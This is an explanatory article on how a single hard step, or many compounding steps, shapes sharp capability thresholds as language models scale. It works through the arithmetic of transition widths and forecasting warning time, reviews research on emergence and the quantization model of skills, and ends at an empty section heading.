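# Weakest-link steps and sharp capability thresholds as AI models scale

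## Why one hard step can decide a whole task

Many tasks that people give AI models succeed only if every step succeeds. A long sum is wrong if one digit is wrong. An attempt to fix a bug fails if the model finds the bug and writes a correct fix but saves it in the wrong file. The steps are rarely equally hard, and the one a given model is most likely to fail is its *weakest-link step*, or hardest step, on that task. Engineers have long used the same idea for machines whose components all have to work.

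Developers tend to train each generation of language models, the programs behind chat assistants and coding agents, with more computing power than the last. Anyone planning for the next generation has to judge it largely from how the current one performs. Task scores can make this hard, because a model that can do all of a task except one step scores near zero, just like a model that can do none of it, though it may be a single improvement away from doing the task well.

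### Steps, scale and two rules

A *step* here is a part of a task that the model must get right to complete the task. *End-to-end success* is the share of attempts in which the model completes the whole task. *Scale* is the size of a model or of its training. Researchers usually measure it by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and plot it on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances multiply compute by the same factor. *Emergence* is near-zero performance over a range of scales followed by a rapid rise.

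Suppose a task has $n$ steps, and the model succeeds at them with probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots, p_n$. If the steps fail independently, so that a mistake at one makes a mistake at another neither more nor less likely, end-to-end success is

$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n.$$

If the steps of a task succeed or fail independently, the chance of completing the task is the product of the chances of completing each step. This is the *product rule*. It leads to *compounding*, where small chances of failure at each step add up to a large chance of failing the whole task. At 99% per step, a 20-step task succeeds 82% of the time and a 200-step task 13% of the time.

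Steps often fail together, though. A model that has misread its instructions will go wrong in several places in the same attempt, and failures that bunch up in this way spoil fewer attempts than independent ones do. In the extreme case, every attempt that gets past the hardest step gets past all the others too, and then

$$P = \min(p_1, p_2, \dots, p_n).$$

The *minimum rule* is that a task's end-to-end success rate can't exceed the success rate of its hardest step, because any attempt that succeeds at the whole task also succeeds at that step.

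### Twenty steps, one of them hard

Suppose a task has 20 steps, and a model gets 19 of them right 99% of the time each and the remaining one right 5% of the time. By the product rule, the model completes the whole task only about 4% of the time, even though its average step accuracy is 94.3%. If all 20 steps had that average accuracy, it would complete the task 31% of the time.

| Easy steps (19) | Hard step (1) | Product rule | Minimum rule |
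|---|---|---|---|
| 94.3% | 94.3% | 31% | 94.3% |
| 99% | 5% | 4.1% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 5% | 4.9% | 5% |
| 99% | 95% | 78% | 95% |

The ordinary average is misleading because it adds the steps' success rates, while the whole task's success rate is their product. If all 20 steps had the same success rate, it would have to be about 85% to give the true 4%. That 85% is the geometric mean of the 20 rates, and a single very low rate lowers it much more than it lowers the ordinary average.

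The third row shows that improving the easy steps helps little. Cutting their failure rate tenfold, from 1% to 0.1%, adds less than one percentage point to end-to-end success, and perfecting them would raise it only to 5%. Raising the hard step's success rate to 95% multiplies end-to-end success by 19. That step is then still the weakest single one, but compounding is the larger problem, since the 19 other steps together spoil about 17% of attempts and the hard step spoils 5%.

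### How the question arose

A language model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text, falls smoothly with scale, a trend observed over more than seven orders of magnitude. Scores on particular tasks have not always improved as smoothly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of cases in which small models did no better than chance and larger ones did much better. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extending the smaller models' curve would not have predicted it. On a test of short additions, subtractions and multiplications, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then rose sharply at about $2 \times 10^{22}$ operations. Google's LaMDA models did the same at about $10^{23}$. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language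 Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), reports related work in which accuracy on three-digit addition was 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion.

Wei and colleagues already suspected that scoring accounted for some of the sudden jumps. If a test demands an exact match over a long answer, small improvements that compound can look like a sudden one. But they thought this explanation was incomplete because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, where the model only has to pick a label. *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (Norelli, 2023), whose author contributed to BIG-bench, reports a related pattern in that collection of more than 200 tests from some 450 authors. Tasks with breakthroughs tended to have several steps or components, or brittle metrics, which give no credit for a near miss. A model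 may fail a task with several steps until it can do one particular step, or a brittle metric may be hiding progress that is already under way.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo modeled how the choice of metric could make smooth improvement look sudden. In their model, the loss on each token (a word fragment or, in a sum, roughly a digit) falls with the number of parameters $N$ as $(N/c)^{\alpha}$, where $c$ is positive and $\alpha$ negative. The chance of getting one token right is then $\exp(-(N/c)^{\alpha})$, and the chance of getting all $L$ tokens of an answer right is roughly that chance raised to the power $L$. Accuracy on whole answers therefore stays low for longer and then rises steeply, even though accuracy per token improves smoothly. For a five-token answer, 50% accuracy per token gives a fully correct answer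 3% of the time, and 90% gives one 59% of the time.

Schaeffer and colleagues then rescored the same GPT-3 outputs by the number of wrong tokens, and the jumps in arithmetic flattened into gradual improvement. With larger test sets, they found that even the small models sometimes got whole answers right. More than 92% of the emergent abilities others had labelled in BIG-bench appeared under just two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grading. They conceded that tokens do not fail independently, and they did not deny that genuine emergence could exist.

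Their formula is the product rule with $L$ equal steps. Since no step is harder than the others, this best-known explanation of sudden jumps relies on compounding, and the jumps it accounts for don't require a weakest link.

Critics replied that the gentler metric is often the wrong one. In an example from Berti and colleagues, a model that answers 2724 to 4237 + 5487 is one token away from the correct answer, 9724, but wrong by 7,000. The 2023 blog essay *Emergent abilities and grokking* accepts that many abrupt curves disappear under another metric, but points out that reasoning often requires a series of steps to all go right. All-or-nothing scoring fits the task when someone needs the correct sum or a working program. Changing the metric also does not always remove the abrupt change. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models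 during training and found that, on two multiple-choice exams, the turning point remained even when the score was the probability given to the right answer.

As of 2026, the metric explanation is still a partial one. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) and *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) both report breaks on continuous measures in small models. Both also report that identical training setups succeed or fail depending on their random starting point. No comparable repeated runs exist for the largest models, and overviews such as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describe the suddenness as contested.

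### Limit, sharpness and predictability

People who discuss hard steps often conflate three claims that each need their own argument: the hardest step limits end-to-end success, it makes the curve of success against scale sharper, and it makes that curve unpredictable.

A task's success rate can't exceed the success rate of any step it requires. This limit follows from arithmetic, so it doesn't depend on scale or on whether the steps fail independently. It applies only when the step is necessary. If the model can reach the goal by another route, or can notice a failed step and repeat it, the relevant rate is the success rate after counting those other routes and retries.

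The limiting step can also be one that looks easy to a person. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, requires knowledge, but also an answer in the expected format. Zhao and colleagues made 80 copies of a small language model, replaced the final layers of each with random values, and trained each copy further on news text with 10% exam questions mixed in. Some copies scored 25%, the score expected from guessing, or higher. The rest scored near 0% because they failed to produce a valid choice, so any knowledge of law or history they retained could not raise their scores.

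The limit alone does not show that success rises sharply as models scale. In the 20-step example, if the easy steps stay at 99% while the hard one improves, end-to-end success is always 83% of the hard step's success rate. Success on the whole task therefore rises as abruptly or as slowly as success on the hard step does.

Two 20-step tasks can produce similar end-to-end scores over three generations of models for different reasons. In the first, success on one hard step goes from 5% to 50% to 95% while the other 19 steps stay at 99%, so end-to-end success goes from 4% to 41% to 78%. In the second, all 20 steps have the same success rate, which goes from 85% to 95% to 99%, so end-to-end success goes from 4% to 36% to 82%. Someone who saw only the end-to-end scores could not tell whether the early models lacked one skill or made errors that compounded across all the steps. Which task has the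 sharper curve depends on how steeply each step improves with scale. Comparing the curves requires a measure of *transition width*, the distance on the log-scale axis over which success rises from 10% to 90%.

Predictability depends on what the forecaster has measured. Schaeffer and colleagues treated it as a separate property from sharpness. In their model, the curve for long answers is steep, but anyone who knows the per-token accuracy and the length of the answer can calculate it. In *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) trained a small neural network on 56,143 BIG-bench records and tested it on results they had held back. Its predictions explained 94% of the variance on emergent tasks and 95% on the others. The gap is small, but they held back results at random, so the network could often use records of the same task from models of similar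 size. Forecasting the performance of a model larger than any on record is harder.

A hard step makes that problem worse when the forecaster looks only at end-to-end success. Suppose the hard step in the example succeeds once in a thousand tries. A benchmark of 100 attempts at the whole task will then show no successes about 92% of the time. If the next model is ten times as likely to succeed at the step, the benchmark will still show none 44% of the time, and the forecaster will miss the improvement. Testing the step by itself, with enough attempts, would reveal it.

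A chance-level score can lead developers to suspect a model's design, as happened with Word in Context, a test in which a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one worked example. Wei and colleagues recount that its developers suspected the architecture or the training objective and proposed a different design. Google's PaLM later scored above chance with the same general design as GPT-3 and roughly eight times the compute of the largest GPT-3 model. Nobody established whether one particular step had held the smaller models back.

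Often nobody can test a step separately, because that requires knowing what the steps are. *Emergent abilities and grokking* gives this as the main reason why emergence is more than an artefact of scoring, because we may not know how to split many real tasks into simpler, predictable parts until somebody has solved them. A forecaster may know the next model's loss precisely and still not know which tasks it will complete. To get around this, Wei and colleagues suggested in 2022 building artificial tasks out of several known sub-tasks, measuring how performance on each sub-task improves with scale, and watching what happens when a model has to combine them.

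## The mathematics of one hard step against many equal steps

Whether a hard step makes a capability curve sharper depends on how success at a single step changes with scale. To work this out, we need a formula for the probability of success at one step and a rule for combining the probabilities across steps.

### A curve for one step

Let $x$ be scale, measured here as the base-10 logarithm of training compute, so that moving one unit to the right multiplies compute by ten. Suppose a model succeeds at a step with probability

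$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(x-b)}}.$$

This is the logistic curve, which has the shape of an S. The step difficulty $b$ is the scale at which the model succeeds half the time, and the steepness $a$ sets how fast success rises around that point. The same formula in terms of the odds of success is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a(x-b).$$

Each unit of scale adds $a$ to the logarithm of the odds, so the distance in scale between any two success rates is the difference in their log odds divided by $a$. With $a = 2$, ten times the compute raises a model's success rate on the step from 50% to 88%, and another factor of ten raises it to 98%. The examples below use $a = 2$ for illustration, but no one has estimated the value for a real step.

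The evidence for S-curves comes mostly from averages over many tasks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fits 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks with a logistic function of the difference between a model's capability and a benchmark's difficulty, which gives a score of 50% when the two are equal. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) fits S-curves to the performance that models can reach after further training, as a function of the compute used in their initial training. This attainable performance rose consistently with compute, but the models' accuracy before further training often did not.

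*EdgeBench* (2026) uses the same curve, but its horizontal axis is the time $t$ that a model spends learning in an environment. Its formula, $S_{\max}/(1+(t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta})$, is a logistic curve in $\ln t$ with steepness $\beta$. The formula closely fits the average of 134 tasks. Results on single tasks are noisy and irregular, and the error shrinks as more tasks are averaged.

So the logistic curve is an assumption for a single step. A benchmark's fitted slope can't substitute for $a$ because, as Ho and colleagues note, it reflects how widely the benchmark's tasks differ in difficulty. An average over easy and hard tasks rises more gradually than any one of them.

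### What dependence between steps can change

However the steps depend on each other, end-to-end success $P$ can't exceed the hardest step's success rate, since completing the task includes getting that step right. There is also a lower limit, because the share of attempts with at least one failure can't exceed the sum of the steps' failure rates. Together,

$$\max\Big(0,\; 1-\sum_i (1-p_i)\Big) \;\le\; P \;\le\; \min_i p_i.$$

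Ten steps that each succeed 95% of the time can therefore give an overall success rate anywhere from 50% to 95%. The rate is 50% if no two steps ever fail in the same attempt, because the ten failure rates then add up. It is 95%, as the minimum rule predicts, if all the steps fail in the same attempts. This happens, for instance, if each attempt has a single score drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and step $i$ succeeds whenever the score is below $p_i$. If the steps are independent, the product rule applies and the rate is about 60%.

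Real success rates can fall between the predictions of the two rules. Suppose a model attempts a ten-step task. Half of its attempts start from a good plan, and each step succeeds 99% of the time. The other half start from a poor plan, and each step succeeds 85% of the time. The average step success rate is 92%, so the product rule predicts that 43% of attempts will succeed. The actual rate is the average of $0.99^{10}$ and $0.85^{10}$, which is 55%.

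Dependence between steps matters much less when a task has a single bottleneck. If the other steps almost never fail, the product and the minimum are nearly equal, as in the 20-step example. The choice of rule mostly affects predictions for tasks with many similarly difficult steps.

On an all-or-nothing task, the chance of end-to-end success equals the product of each step's success rate given that all earlier steps succeeded. If each step's overall success rate is used instead, a shared cause of failure makes true success higher than the product. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) gets the direction of this effect wrong when it calls the product rule an upper bound on success. It argues that an error at one step may make the next step harder, but the attempt has already failed at the first error, so later errors can't lower end-to-end success further.

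*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on chains of subtasks in simulated web services, and the product rule fit the results much better on short chains than on long ones. On chains of two, the product of the subtask success rates predicted 84.4% success and the models achieved 84.3%. On chains of 20, the prediction was 41.4% and the result was 74.4%. Part of that gap comes from grading, since the grader checked only the final subtask and the earlier ones that later work depended on. The rest plausibly comes from shared causes, because a model that handles the early part of a chain tends to handle the later part too.

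The failures on these long chains also clustered. Of 219 failed runs, 169 did all the work correctly but then delivered a final answer that the grader rejected, and 167 of those came from two of the nine simulated environments. In those two environments, the last step was close to a weakest-link step.

In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026), by contrast, failures were nearly independent. Fifteen models wrote short texts under up to 12 constraints at once, such as avoiding a letter or writing exactly three paragraphs. The average correlation between two constraints' failures was 0.067. Correlations were highest between constraints that depend on the same feature of the text. For example, a wrong number of sentences breaks several constraints at once.

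The pooled figures still don't follow the product rule. With eight constraints, models met each one about 41% of the time and all eight 5.7% of the time, whereas $0.41^8$ is less than 0.1%. One reason is that the average mixes strong and weak models. A single model at 90% per constraint would meet all eight 43% of the time, which alone would add almost three percentage points to the average of 15 models. The product rule applies to one model on one set of steps, and putting averages into it can give answers that are far too low.

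### How wide the transition is

If a task has $n$ equally hard, independent steps, each with success rate $p$, the success rate for the whole task is $P = p^n$. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) derives this formula for a model that needs $m$ skills in order and has no spare steps for retries. In that paper, each step's success rate is the chance of choosing the right skill times the chance of carrying it out. The modeller partly chooses what counts as one step, and a single "hard step" may contain several smaller ones.

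To reach end-to-end success $q$, each step needs a success rate of $q^{1/n}$. Putting this into the logistic formula gives the scale at which it happens:

$$x_q = b - \frac{1}{a}\ln\left(q^{-1/n}-1\right).$$

The transition width is $x_{0.9} - x_{0.1}$. Three cases are enough to show what compounding does.

- **One hard step, with the others already reliable.** End-to-end success equals the hard step's success rate. The odds are 1 to 9 at 10% and 9 to 1 at 90%, so the width is $2\ln 9/a = 4.39/a$, and the midpoint is at $b$.
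- **Ten equal steps.** End-to-end success of 10% needs 79.4% per step, and 90% needs 98.95%. The logarithms of the odds at those rates are 1.35 and 4.55, so the width is $3.20/a$. The midpoint needs 93.3% per step, which puts it $2.63/a$ to the right of $b$.
- **Infinitely many equal steps.** When $n$ is large, each step must be very reliable before the task succeeds at all. Its failure rate is then close to $e^{-a(x-b)}$, and $P$ approaches $\exp(-n e^{-a(x-b)})$. The width approaches $\ln(\ln 0.1/\ln 0.9)/a = 3.08/a$.

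The third case uses the approximation $(1-\varepsilon)^N \approx e^{-\varepsilon N}$ for $N$ steps that each fail with a small probability $\varepsilon$. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) proves that $e^{-\varepsilon N}$ is also an upper bound on the probability of success for any $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1.

| Equal steps | Midpoint, to the right of $b$ | Width, 10% to 90% | Distance from 0.1% to 10% |
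|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4.39/a | 4.71/a |
| 2 | 0.88/a | 3.69/a | 2.65/a |
| 5 | 1.91/a | 3.31/a | 1.63/a |
| 10 | 2.63/a | 3.20/a | 1.35/a |
| 100 | 4.97/a | 3.10/a | 1.12/a |
| Very many | (ln n + 0.37)/a | 3.08/a | 1.10/a |

When steps are equally steep, a single bottleneck gives a slightly wider transition than compounding. At $a = 2$, success rises from 10% to 90% over a 157-fold increase in compute on the one-step task and a 40-fold increase on the ten-step task. Most of the narrowing happens within the first few steps, and further steps mainly delay the rise. Going from ten steps to a hundred hardly changes the width but moves the midpoint another $2.33/a$ to the right.

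The delay and the narrowing both depend on the steps succeeding or failing independently. If the ten equal steps always succeeded or failed together, the task would follow the single-step curve exactly.

The figure of $4.39/a$ also depends on how reliable the other steps are. If nine other steps stay at 99% at every scale, end-to-end success can't exceed 91.4%, and it rises very slowly as it approaches 90%. Going from 10% to 90% end to end then requires the hard step to go from 10.9% to 98.5%, which takes $6.29/a$. In the 20-step example the ceiling was 83%, so success would never reach 90%.

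If the nine easier steps also improve with scale, the task's curve lies between the two cases, and its position depends on how much harder the hard step is. If the gap in difficulty is $3/a$, each easier step is at 95% when the hard step is at 50%, and the width is $3.51/a$. If the gap is $5/a$, each easier step is at 99.3% and the width is $4.05/a$. A step only somewhat harder than the rest therefore gives a curve closer to that of ten equal steps than to that of one hard step.

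Psychologists have used a logistic curve raised to a power to model tests taken by people. Bolt, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Application of Asymmetric IRT Modeling to Discrete-Option Multiple-Choice Test Items*, applied it to a computing certificate exam with 648 candidates. The exam showed the answer options one at a time, and to get a question right, a candidate had to judge every option correctly up to the last right answer. The right answers came at random positions, so different candidates needed different numbers of correct judgments on the same question. This made the exam close to a natural experiment on the number of steps.

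As the number of options rose from one to four, the share of correct answers on questions with a single right answer fell from 64% to 31%. The fitted curves moved right and became steeper, as the formula predicts. The best-fitting power rose only from 0.62 to 1.82. Four independent and equally hard judgments would have quadrupled it, so these steps compounded less than the simple product rule predicts. The horizontal axis here was the estimated ability of human candidates, not the scale of models.

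### The same task plotted against step accuracy

Compounding narrows the transition only slightly. This may seem to conflict with the well-known picture of many small improvements turning into a sudden jump, but that picture uses a different horizontal axis. *Emergent abilities and grokking* plots the chance that $k$ coins all come up heads against the chance that a single coin does. With many coins, the curve is almost flat, then rises sharply near the right-hand edge.

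For ten equal steps, the curve $P = p^{10}$ passes through these points:

| Success at each step | All ten equal steps | One hard step, others perfect |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 50% |
| 80% | 10.7% | 80% |
| 90% | 34.9% | 90% |
| 95% | 59.9% | 95% |
| 99% | 90.4% | 99% |

A lone hard step gives a straight line on this plot, because end-to-end success equals the hard step's success rate. If the other steps are imperfect but fixed, the line is still straight but less steep. For ten equal steps, the slope is $10p^9$. An extra percentage point per step adds about 0.02 points to end-to-end success when the steps are at 50%, and about 9 points when they are at 99%.

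This bend largely disappears when the curve is plotted against scale, because step accuracy improves more slowly near the top. Going from 50% to 90% on a logistic step takes $2.20/a$ of scale, and going from 90% to 99% takes another $2.40/a$. Each point of step accuracy adds the most to overall success near the top, where it also takes the most compute to gain, so the two effects nearly cancel. At its steepest, the ten-step curve rises at a rate of $0.35a$ per unit of scale, compared with $0.25a$ for one step.

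In the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used for long answers, a longer answer shifts the accuracy curve without changing its steepness. With the constants rewritten as positive numbers, the chance of getting one token right is $\exp(-cN^{-\alpha})$. Raising this to the power $L$ gives the chance of getting all $L$ tokens right, $\exp(-LcN^{-\alpha})$, which is the same curve with a larger constant. Plotted against $\ln N$, the curve for $L$ tokens is the one-token curve moved to the right by $(\ln L)/\alpha$, and both curves rise from 10% to 90% over a width of $3.08/\alpha$. Whole-answer accuracy looks abrupt next to token accuracy because most of its rise happens when token accuracy is already high and flattening out.

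Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, derived the same result for steps that share one exponent $\alpha$. If steps follow this formula, nobody can tell from the end-to-end curve alone whether a task has one difficult step or a hundred easier ones.

### How much warning each task gives

One measure of how much warning a forecaster gets before success becomes common is the distance in scale between 0.1% and 10% success. With one smooth hard step, the log-odds of success rise from $-6.91$ to $-2.20$ over this range, a distance of $4.71/a$. With ten equal steps, success per step rises from 50.1% to 79.4%, a distance of only $1.35/a$.

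So a smooth bottleneck gives about three and a half times as much warning as compounding. At $a = 2$, compute would grow 226-fold between 0.1% and 10% with a smooth bottleneck, and 4.7-fold with compounding. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of frontier models has grown by a factor of four to five a year. If it grew by a factor of 4.5 a year, a smooth bottleneck would give about three and a half years of warning, and compounding about one year.

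The reason shows up in how fast success grows in relative terms. For independent logistic steps,

$$\frac{d\ln P}{dx} = \sum_i a_i(1-p_i),$$

so each step contributes its steepness times its failure rate. At 0.1% end-to-end success, a lone hard step contributes almost exactly $a$. Ten equal steps are each failing about half the time at that point, and together they contribute $5a$. Their combined success passes through the very low percentages about five times as fast.

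This warning is useful only to someone who runs enough attempts. At a success rate of 0.1%, it takes about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. A benchmark of 100 attempts gives the same chance only once the rate reaches about 3%. The distance from 3% to 10% is $1.30/a$ for the lone hard step and $0.49/a$ for ten equal steps. On the same assumptions about compute, the warning shrinks to about a year for the lone hard step and four or five months for the ten equal steps.

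Hu and colleagues measured these low rates by sampling up to 100,000 answers per question, stopping once one or two had passed. They found success rates of around one in 100,000 in small models. They then used results from models with up to 1.5 billion parameters to predict how often a 2.4-billion-parameter model would write correct programs on a standard coding test. They predicted 5.987% and measured 5.990%. For a second series of models, they predicted 4.40% and measured 4.28%.

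Their results are also a reason not to rely too much on the figure of $4.71/a$. That figure depends on the lower tail of the logistic curve, where success falls tenfold for each $2.30/a$ decrease in scale. The curve $\exp(-cN^{-\alpha})$, which fitted three of their tasks well, falls much faster. On that curve the distance from 0.1% to 10% is $\ln 3/\alpha = 1.10/\alpha$, whether the task has one step or many. They measured whole tasks, so their fits don't establish how a single hard step behaves at very low success rates. The long warning from a smooth bottleneck was derived for logistic steps, so a forecaster would have to check the shape of the curve before counting on it.

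If a hard step is nearly all-or-nothing, there is no useful warning before models start to succeed at it. With a steepness of 20, success on the step rises from 0.1% to 10% while compute grows by a factor of 1.7. A developer who multiplies compute by ten between models would probably have no model in that range. If nine other steps had already reached 95% by then, end-to-end success would go from zero to 63% in one generation, and tests of the whole task would not have detected the earlier improvement in those nine steps.

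Training many copies of a model at each size could restore some of the advance warning of a sharp jump. In the small models that Zhao and colleagues trained, results within a single series of runs jumped abruptly with scale, but the distribution of results across repeated runs changed gradually. A developer who trains only one model of each size sees only one result from the distribution at that size.

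### When a hard step does sharpen the curve

From these widths it follows that a bottleneck doesn't sharpen a curve merely by being a bottleneck. One condition under which it does is that the hard step has a larger $a$ than the others. The lone hard step has a width of $4.39/a_{\text{hard}}$ and ten equal steps have one of $3.20/a_{\text{other}}$, so the bottleneck gives the sharper curve if

$$a_{\text{hard}} > \frac{4.39}{3.20}\,a_{\text{other}} \approx 1.37\,a_{\text{other}}.$$

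For any larger number of equal steps, the hard step needs to be at most 1.42 times as steep as each of them to make success rise as sharply. If the hard step has a steepness of 4 and each of the ten equal steps has a steepness of 2, success rises from 10% to 90% over a 13-fold increase in compute on the bottleneck task and a 40-fold increase on the comparison task.

Difficulty and steepness are separate quantities in the formula. A very hard step can improve slowly, which makes the curve rise late and gradually. Some hard steps may be steep, for instance if a step depends on a method that a model either has or lacks.

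Hu and colleagues proved a related result for their own curve. If success on each required step follows $\exp(-c_iN^{-\alpha_i})$ with its own exponent, end-to-end success grows quickly at first, while the fast-improving steps drive the gains, and then more slowly as the slowest-improving step causes most of the failures. On this measure, improvement on a chain of required steps can slow down as models grow but can't speed up.

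Yet improvement did accelerate on five of the eight unusual pattern-learning tasks that Hu and colleagues tested. On the other three, the smallest models had too few successes to tell. The researchers proposed that a model may contain several ways of solving a task, and that a faster-improving one overtakes the rest. Mathematically, this produces an accelerating curve, which fitted the data better, but they describe their test of the idea as superficial. If they are right, the sharpest rises in their data came from a new way of solving the task rather than from a required step that had been a bottleneck.

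The other condition is that something outside the step amplifies small differences in it. *Emergent abilities and grokking* uses the example of an athlete learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. Jump height grows smoothly with training, while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Suppose average height grows by $g$ centimetres per unit of $x$, and individual jumps follow a logistic distribution around that average with scale $s$. The chance of clearing the hurdle is then a logistic curve with steepness $a = g/s$. If the average grows by 10 cm per unit and $s$ is 5 cm, the width is 2.2 units. For a more consistent athlete, with an $s$ of 1 cm, the width is 0.44 units, although the average jump improves no faster. A strict pass mark on a model's output has the same effect when the output varies little between attempts.

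Voting among repeated answers is another amplifier. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula in which requiring a lead of $k$ votes multiplies the log-odds of getting a step right by $k$. Voting helps only where the model is right more than half the time, and *LEAD* (2026) reports hard steps where models are consistently wrong.

### Two hard steps

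Many tasks may have more than one step that a given model can't yet do. Take two steps of equal steepness with difficulties $b_1 < b_2$, and assume that the rest are reliable. If the steps are independent,

$$P = \frac{1}{\left(1+e^{-a(x-b_1)}\right)\left(1+e^{-a(x-b_2)}\right)}.$$

The harder step takes over quickly as the two move apart:

| Gap, $b_2-b_1$ | Midpoint, to the right of $b_2$ | Width, 10% to 90% |
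|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88/a | 3.69/a |
| 2/a | 0.22/a | 3.94/a |
| 4/a | 0.04/a | 4.27/a |
| Very large | 0 | 4.39/a |

With a large gap, the curve looks just like that of a single hard step at $b_2$, so it can't be used to tell that the easier step was ever an obstacle. This can mislead a forecaster who has found only the easier step, tests it separately, and expects the task to work once the model passes it. Suppose the gap is $6/a$, which at $a = 2$ is a thousandfold difference in compute. When the model reaches 90% on the first hard step, it is still at 2.2% on the second, and end-to-end success is only 2%. Reaching 50% end-to-end success takes a further increase in compute of roughly 80-fold.

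To someone who sees only whole-task scores, this looks like a second delay. A developer who trains a model specifically on the first hard step would see the same delay. Perfecting that step at this point would raise end-to-end success only from 2.0% to 2.2%, though the improvement will make a larger difference once the second step stops failing.

A plateau partway up needs an extra ingredient, because an attempt that requires both steps can't succeed more often than the harder one does. The usual way to get one is for the harder step to matter only some of the time. If a fraction $f$ of attempts need it,

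$$P = p_1\,(1-f+f\,p_2).$$

With $f = 0.4$ and a gap of $10/a$, success first climbs to 54% as the model learns the first step. It then rises only to 64% over the next $5.6/a$ of scale, which at $a = 2$ is a 640-fold increase in compute, before climbing again towards 100%. Someone who looked only at the plateau might conclude that scaling had stopped working on the task. Guessing at the second step can also produce a plateau, since a model that guesses at random among four options would level off at about 25%.

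*An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) models a mixed task whose subtasks need skills at different levels. It finds that the separate rises in performance merge into one smooth transition when those levels are spread widely around a single peak. This smoothing applies to scores that average over subtasks. If a single attempt needs every skill, success on the whole task stays low until the model has the hardest one.

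## Theories in which an ability waits for its last missing skill

A hard step sharpens a capability curve mainly when success at it rises steeply with scale. Several theories of learning in neural networks offer reasons why it could rise this way. In most of them, a network acquires each skill as a whole unit and fails at a task that needs several skills until it has the last one. One well-known theory of how skills combine instead predicts gradual improvement.

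### Skills that a network learns whole

To reconcile the smooth fall in loss with the sudden appearance of some abilities, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that predicting text breaks down into a large number of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. A network either has a quantum or lacks it. Some quanta help more often than others, and a well-trained network learns the most useful ones first. They also assume that usefulness follows a power law, so that the $k$-th quantum helps with a randomly chosen prediction with probability

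$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}.$$

Suppose each prediction depends on a single quantum, and learning that quantum lowers the prediction's loss by a fixed amount. Once a network has learned the first $n$ quanta, the average loss it could still remove is proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, $n$ grows in proportion to model size, and many small drops in loss combine into a smooth power law. More data lowers the loss in a similar way. If a network needs a fixed number of examples to learn a quantum, one that is ten times rarer needs ten times as much data.

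The theory concerns average loss, but it applies directly to tasks with several required steps. Suppose a task needs the quanta ranked 10th, 200th and 5,000th. A model that has just learned the 200th must grow 25-fold before it learns the 5,000th, and until then it scores zero on the task. With $\alpha = 0.083$, a value that fits real language models, the removable part of the loss falls by about 23% over the same range. Each step succeeds either always or never, so the product rule and the minimum rule give the same answer. Michaud and colleagues suggest forecasting when a model will learn a skill by estimating how often the skill would help with predictions in the training text. For a task that needs several skills, the forecast would depend on the rarest one.

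Michaud and colleagues' clearest evidence comes from an artificial problem called sparse parity. A network receives a string of bits and must work out whether the number of ones among a few of them is odd or even, without being told which bits count. They mixed 500 such problems, each depending on three of 100 bits, and made some far more common than others. They then trained small networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 units. The average loss fell as a power law in model size, data and training time. But networks learned each individual problem only above a rough threshold of scale, and they learned the common problems first. The thresholds were noisier for model size than for data, possibly because a network's random starting point affects which problems it learns.

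Michaud and colleagues found a less tidy pattern in real text. They measured loss on about 10 million tokens for open language models from the Pythia family, at sizes from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters. Borrowing from genetics, they call a prediction *monogenic* if one quantum decides it and *polygenic* if several quanta each improve it. Loss on some tokens dropped at one particular model size, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes. If the theory is right, most tokens are polygenic.

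The effects of quanta on a polygenic prediction add up, so each new one brings some improvement, whereas learning one skill for a task with several required steps brings none while another required skill is missing. Gradual improvement on most tokens is therefore compatible with sudden improvement on all-or-nothing tasks, but the gradual improvement isn't evidence for the sudden kind.

Michaud and colleagues said discreteness was probably their riskiest assumption, and they accept that a smooth underlying process might explain language models more simply. They trained each model size only once, so a sudden drop in loss on a single token could also be noise. They tried to find the quanta directly by grouping 10,000 tokens according to how training on each would change the smallest model's parameters. Group size fell with rank at a slope of about −1.24, while the theory predicts −1.08. They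 put the uncertainty in the slope at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with the theory but a weak test of it.

Later work has extended the model. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) derives a scaling law in which parameters and unique text jointly limit the number of skills learned, and repeated passes over the same text add no new rare skills. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) uses the model to argue that a more expressive architecture learns more skills on the same budget. Both derivations assume that skills are discrete.

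### Why learning one skill can be abrupt

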